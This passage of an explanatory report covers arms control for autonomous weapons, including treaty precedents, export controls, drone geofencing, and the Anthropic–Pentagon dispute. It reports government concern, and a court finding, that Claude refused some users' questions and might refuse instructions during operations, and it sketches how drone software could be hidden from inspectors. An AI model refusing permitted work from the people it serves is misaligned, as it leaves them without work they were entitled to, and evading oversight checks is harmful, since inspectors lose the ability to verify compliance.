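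| Chemical weapons | Low against troops with protective equipment | Good for factories and declared stocks | Very strong |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Poor | Moderate, and mostly about attacks on people |

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for a treaty made in advance. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely. It prohibits weapons designed to blind people permanently and forbids their transfer to "any State or non-State entity". The treaty has no inspections, yet no army is known to have fielded these lasers on a large scale. But armies gave up very little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and the treaty still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or guide bombs.

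Giving up mines was a greater sacrifice. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty, and its members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The ban also influenced some states that never joined. The United States, which had already stopped exporting these mines, used very few for years. But in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

The treaty has since lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Their withdrawals took effect over the following winter. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this and doesn't let a state complete a withdrawal during a war. These governments had supported the ban while the danger of invasion seemed remote.

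Autonomous weapons could follow the same path. A government might sign a ban in peacetime, then leave it when an enemy's jammers begin to bring down its piloted drones. A ban only on targeting people would give it less reason to leave, since it could still use autonomous weapons against missiles and tanks. But both armies in Ukraine spend much of their effort hunting individual soldiers with drones, so even this narrower ban would limit them considerably.

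The ban on chemical weapons is the best case for inspections. The treaty came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemicals, and still visit chemical plants. Syria used chemical weapons even after it joined in 2013, and international investigators established this from samples, munitions and witnesses. The ban didn't prevent these attacks, but it gave other states an agreed rule and a body of experts to prove that Syria had broken it.

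A ban on unpredictable weapons is the proposal most like the laser ban, because few commanders want a weapon whose effects they can't foresee. The removal of this proposal from the September text is therefore a bad sign for the harder ones.

### How would anyone check?

Chemical weapons leave physical traces, and destroying the world's declared stocks took decades. A drone's autonomy may be just a software setting, so an inspector who examines the hardware may learn only that the drone could operate autonomously or under human control.

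An army could hide forbidden drone software by removing it before an inspection. Suppose the software is on 100 of the army's 10,000 drones. An inspector who examines 300 drones at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But if a technician needs ten minutes to reinstall the legal software on each drone, ten technicians can clean all 100 in an hour and forty minutes, then put the forbidden program back when the inspector leaves.

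A treaty could instead require armies to keep records. For each attack, a sealed recorder could store the image of the target, the time an operator approved the attack, and a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software. Investigators could then compare the records with the wreckage and with reports of civilian deaths. This would be hard to do for a drone that has no radio link and explodes on its target, because it destroys its own recorder. Such a system would rest on the principle of traceability, which the GGE dropped in September.

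States would also have to show outsiders information they consider secret. Turkey stated for the record that the September report should not be read as requiring governments to share source code or training data. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would be easier to accept, but a government that was cheating would be unlikely to share evidence of it.

Some violations would leave physical evidence. A drone with no receiver can't have waited for an operator's approval after launch. If its code also lists people as targets, investigators would have good evidence that someone had broken a ban on targeting people. Ukrainian officials relied on similar evidence at Zaporizhzhia, but encryption could have hidden the code from them. The accused side's enemy would usually hold the evidence, so a treaty would need a neutral laboratory to examine captured weapons.

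Checks of this kind identify violators only after an attack. They could still discourage armies that care about their allies or about prosecution, but they would do little to reassure a government that fears a surprise attack by a large autonomous force. Such a government may want to keep a similar force of its own.

### Groups that sign nothing

An armed group can't join the CCW, but the law of war still binds it during a conflict, and some groups accept further rules when asked. More than 50 have signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines offered by Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with armed groups. A movement that hopes to govern one day has reason to care about its reputation, but Islamic State and drug cartels don't have that reason.

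A treaty could do more by limiting which weapons reach armed groups. States that never made autonomous weapons for hunting people would have none for a corrupt officer to sell or an insurgent to capture, and fewer of their soldiers would learn to build them. A ban on transfers to armed groups, like the one in the laser protocol, would also make it harder for a state to arm a militia openly, but it would probably not stop a government willing to do so in secret.

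The chemical weapons treaty may be the most useful model for dealing with private builders. It obliges each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to develop or possess such weapons. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has also required all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Neither measure is foolproof. Islamic State made and used mustard gas in parts of Iraq and Syria that no government controlled.

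Such a law would be harder to write for autonomous weapons, because a program that lets a drone follow a cyclist is legal and useful until somebody connects it to an explosive. The law would have to punish people for connecting the two, or for intending to, rather than for possessing the drone or the code. It could rarely be enforced in a war zone, but in a country with working police, officers could arrest someone for fitting target-recognition software to an armed drone before he had picked a target.

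## Can manufacturers, exporters and AI companies stop the spread?

Governments can refuse export licences and companies can turn away customers without waiting for a treaty, so they can act much faster than diplomats. But a refusal stops a buyer only if nobody else will sell the same thing, which is much more likely for a large military drone than for a microchip.

### Export controls

Groups of supplier states agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each member writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement set up in 1987, has 35 members. Its strictest controls cover missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members start from a "strong presumption of denial" for these exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Wassenaar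 Arrangement, with 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including many smaller drones. Neither group can overrule a member that approves a sale. Russia belongs to both groups, and China belongs to neither but keeps its own list.

The United States has loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime twice. In 2020 it dropped the presumption that it would deny exports of some large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h. In September 2025 it began reviewing drone exports case by case, as it does sales of fighter jets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Reuters (2025) reported that this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

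The main weakness of controls on large drones is that buyers can turn to rival sellers. China is outside the MTCR, and Turkey's best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg, so it escapes the strictest limits. When the United States refused to sell armed drones in the 2010s, several of its partners in the Middle East bought Chinese ones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an American official as saying the new policy would make the United States the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

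These controls still have some effect on large drones, because few companies build them and buyers need ground stations, trained crews and years of spare parts. The seller knows the customer and can cut off the spares later. A shop that sells a camera drone has less leverage, because it may never hear from the buyer again.

Governments have largely given up on controlling small drones by how long they can fly. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security raised the flight time at which its national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the bureau reasoned that universities openly teach the know-how behind drones that fly for an hour or more, and open-source communities share it, so the old controls burdened American companies without stopping anyone.

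American companies can now export a drone that flies about 255 km (two hours and fifty minutes at 90 km/h) to most countries without a licence, unless the buyer is a military user in China, Russia or another listed country. Stricter rules still apply to drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. According to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* (2026), these rules are meant to stop adversaries from buying a cheap drone and removing its expensive camera.

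China moved in a similar direction on 18 November 2026. According to Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, its exporters need a licence for drones that can fly for three hours or more. Exporters only have to file information before each shipment of drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and handle strong gusts. In *How China’s drone export control adjustments help balance development and security* (2026), the state-run Global Times describes the package as easing the rules for complete drones and tightening them for key components.

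The components on China's list include autopilots designed for drones, some engines, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. Restricting the radio equipment could slow down someone who wants to direct a swarm, but a swarm that chooses its own targets doesn't need the radio link. An attacker who can't buy a listed autopilot can download the ArduPilot software and run it on a general-purpose circuit board. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements, so the effect of the controls depends largely on which applicants it rejects.

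These range, payload and endurance thresholds are the same whether a person or a program selects the target. The drones Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia did not need a long range or an expensive computer.

### Foreign chips in Russian drones

Russia's drones provide an unusually good test of controls on components, because Ukraine collects the wreckage and reads the markings on the chips. The United States and the EU restricted chip exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

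In mid-August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, one of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, near Kyiv. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence report that lists nearly 100 foreign parts in the wreck. Of the twelve parts with markings that showed their age, seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so Russia can't have taken them from stocks it built up before the war. One of them, an American company's diode, dated from the seventh week of 2026, about six months before the drone was shot down.

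The intelligence report comes from a party to the war, but date codes are easier to check than most wartime claims. The reporters sent the manufacturers pictures of the parts. Two replied that they had stopped doing business with Russia and had complied with the rules, but they didn't explain how the parts got there. A third didn't respond.

It is harder to say how many foreign parts still get past export controls. The Irish Times (2026) reports almost 500 in a Geran-2, the older propeller-driven model, while IO+ gives 294 for those built at Russia's Alabuga plant. The investigators presumably counted differently, and the higher total may only reflect a more careful teardown. Counts by country also disagree. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) lists 98 foreign parts in a Geran-4, 76 of them American and 10 Chinese, but Militarnyi's *Defence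 Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the identified parts in that model were Chinese.

Customs officers miss these parts partly because Russia needs so few of them compared with the number of chips shipped worldwide. Russia reportedly planned to make 11,000 strike drones in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). If each contained 98 foreign parts, Russia would need about 1.1 million parts a month, or 13 million a year. The world's factories ship more than a trillion semiconductor devices a year, or roughly 77,000 for every part Russia would need. Many of the parts are smaller than a fingernail, and smugglers pass them through three or four intermediaries, according to Albeu's *Investigation into Russian drones* (2026).

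Wreckage is also one-sided evidence, because it contains only the parts that got through. In Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026), a Ukrainian official says that newer drones contain virtually no Dutch components and credits work with partner governments. Shumlianskyi says that sanctions complicate Russia's logistics and raise its costs, and that Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics identified in Geran-2s by May 2026. Russia has clearly had to change suppliers. To find out whether the controls also reduced the number of drones, we would need to know what Russia paid for its chips and how many it tried and failed to buy.

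### Limits built into drones

A manufacturer can also build restrictions into its drones. For about a decade, DJI's software stopped its drones from taking off near airports, prisons and other sensitive sites unless the owner got permission. American law had never required these blocks, and DJI replaced them with warnings in much of Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. It argued that pilots should take responsibility for where they fly.

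Nobody has good figures on how much difference the blocks made. They were probably most useful against pilots who didn't know the rules, because anyone determined to break the rules could already buy software that removed the blocks. In the war in Ukraine, Russian programmers distributed altered DJI software, known as 1001, to do the same.

Identification signals have the same weakness. The FAA requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. DJI's drones already sent a similar signal when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian officials complained that Russian troops were using DJI's receivers to find and attack drone pilots. Soldiers responded by altering the drones' software to turn off or falsify the signal. Someone who builds a drone from parts can leave the transmitter out. The signals still help police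 at airports and stadiums, who can ignore the identified drones and concentrate on the rest.

Withdrawing from a market doesn't work well either once a product is common. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through resellers. Russell's proposal that manufacturers check their customers has the same weakness, because a reseller can pass the check and then sell to someone who would fail it.

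Suppliers have much more power over a product that depends on their continuing service. In February 2026 SpaceX began blocking Starlink satellite terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list, after Russian forces had mounted smuggled terminals on attack drones. Russian military bloggers soon complained of lost connections. Users can't get around this with a software patch, as they can with a no-fly zone, because SpaceX owns the satellites. But the block affects only drones that need a connection, so it gives armies another reason to want drones that can operate without one.

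### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review, "when possible", how customers planned to use the robots. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

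Ghost Robotics, which supplied the robot dogs for the US Marines' gun trials, didn't sign the pledge. Foundation, the start-up that later sent humanoids to Ukraine, also seeks military work. The pledge therefore didn't cover the companies most interested in doing what it prohibited.

There is no public evidence that any of the six companies that signed the pledge has armed a robot itself, but their customers may have. The gun-carrying robot dogs that the Chinese army showed in 2024 looked like Unitree models, although Unitree says it doesn't sell to the army. They could be Unitree's even if that is true, because anyone can buy one of its dogs online for a few thousand dollars or less and resell it. Boston Dynamics charged about $75,000 for its Spot robot when it went on general sale, mostly to companies that wanted support and updates, so it has a better chance of finding out what its customers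 do. A pledge like this is easiest to keep for expensive robots, which poor armed groups are least likely to buy.

### A rifle that took orders from ChatGPT

AI companies can watch how customers use their models, because the models usually run on computers the companies control. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer known as STS 3D, who had connected OpenAI's voice software to a motorised rifle mount. In a video that spread widely, he told the system he was under attack from the front left and front right, and the mount turned and fired. OpenAI's rules forbid customers to use its models to develop or use weapons, and the company said it had identified the violation and told him to stop before reporters asked about it.

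The mount wasn't an autonomous weapon, at least in that exchange, because the man said where to shoot and OpenAI's model only turned his words into movements. That task was simple enough that other speech programs, including ones he could run at home, could have done it. OpenAI's action may have had more effect on people who saw the video and wanted to copy it with the easiest tool available. It would do less against a builder who didn't publish videos and described his project as a camera mount.

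### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The armed forces were already using Claude on classified systems when the Pentagon asked Anthropic for the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reports that Hegseth warned the company he would end its $200 million contract or designate it a supply chain risk. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's request in February 2026.

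NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic said Claude wasn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that the Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for them. The two sides still disagreed about who should decide on such uses. President Trump accused the company of trying to dictate military policy to elected officials. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse an instruction during an operation.

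On 3 March Hegseth used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including work by its contractors. Anthropic sued over both bans, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic on 26 March. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026), she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. In August she ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of it for criticising the government, TechSpot reports. But she added that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose another AI vendor, according to MeriTalk.

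The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other ban by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority didn't require hostile intent because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person", while the law in the California case is about sabotage by an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government's evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the Act required malicious intent too.

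Some of the government's case had weakened by then. Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, and the government no longer claimed that the company could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The concern about refusals is still fair, but it applies to any model trained to decline some requests, including models from Anthropic's rivals. It is a better reason to test every model before giving it a critical job than to ban one company's products.

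The Pentagon and Anthropic also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Such terms would exclude far more than the two uses Anthropic names.

For now, Lin's injunction blocks one ban and the other remains in force. The Pentagon had planned to finish phasing out Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and that the government urged it on 18 November to decline. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels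 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What other AI companies allow

Anthropic's main competitors had already relaxed their rules on military work.

| Company | Change in its terms |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed a general ban on military use in January 2024; signed a Pentagon agreement for classified systems in February 2026 |
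| Google | Dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025 |
| Meta | Opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, despite a general ban on military use |
| xAI | Reportedly accepted "all lawful" uses on classified systems in February 2026 |

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic and said it had similar red lines. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but says the Pentagon won't use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or policy requires human control. This promise is much narrower than it first appears, because Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons select targets without a person approving each strike. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on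 board. This restriction keeps the model off the drone, but a drone could still receive targets from a cloud model over a data link.

### When somebody else will sell

Suppose a buyer can approach five suppliers, each of which has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the buyer will probably find a willing supplier even though each one is likely to refuse. Real companies also watch each other. One company's refusal might embarrass the rest into refusing, or alert them that a large contract is available.

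Openly released models make refusal even less effective, because they trail the best closed models by only months. If a closed model refuses to help an armed group write targeting code, the group can use an open one instead.

The big AI companies may have little influence over the spread of the small drones that have caused the most alarm. The drones at Zaporizhzhia needed only a small vision program, not a model like Claude. A refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI matters more for systems that plan attacks, coordinate many weapons or break into computers, where a stronger model gives the user a real advantage. A few months' delay in those areas could give an army time to test a system, or defenders time to repair their software.

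Refusing can also backfire. If the most cautious supplier leaves, the customer may end up with a model with fewer limits and no supplier willing to object to how it is used. But a supplier that never leaves has little influence over how the customer uses its product. Anthropic's refusal at least forced the Pentagon to defend its position in public and before judges, which a quiet compromise would not have done.

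Refusing has become riskier, however. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, could survive that, but a small drone-software company that sells mostly to the Pentagon and its contractors probably couldn't survive a similar ban.
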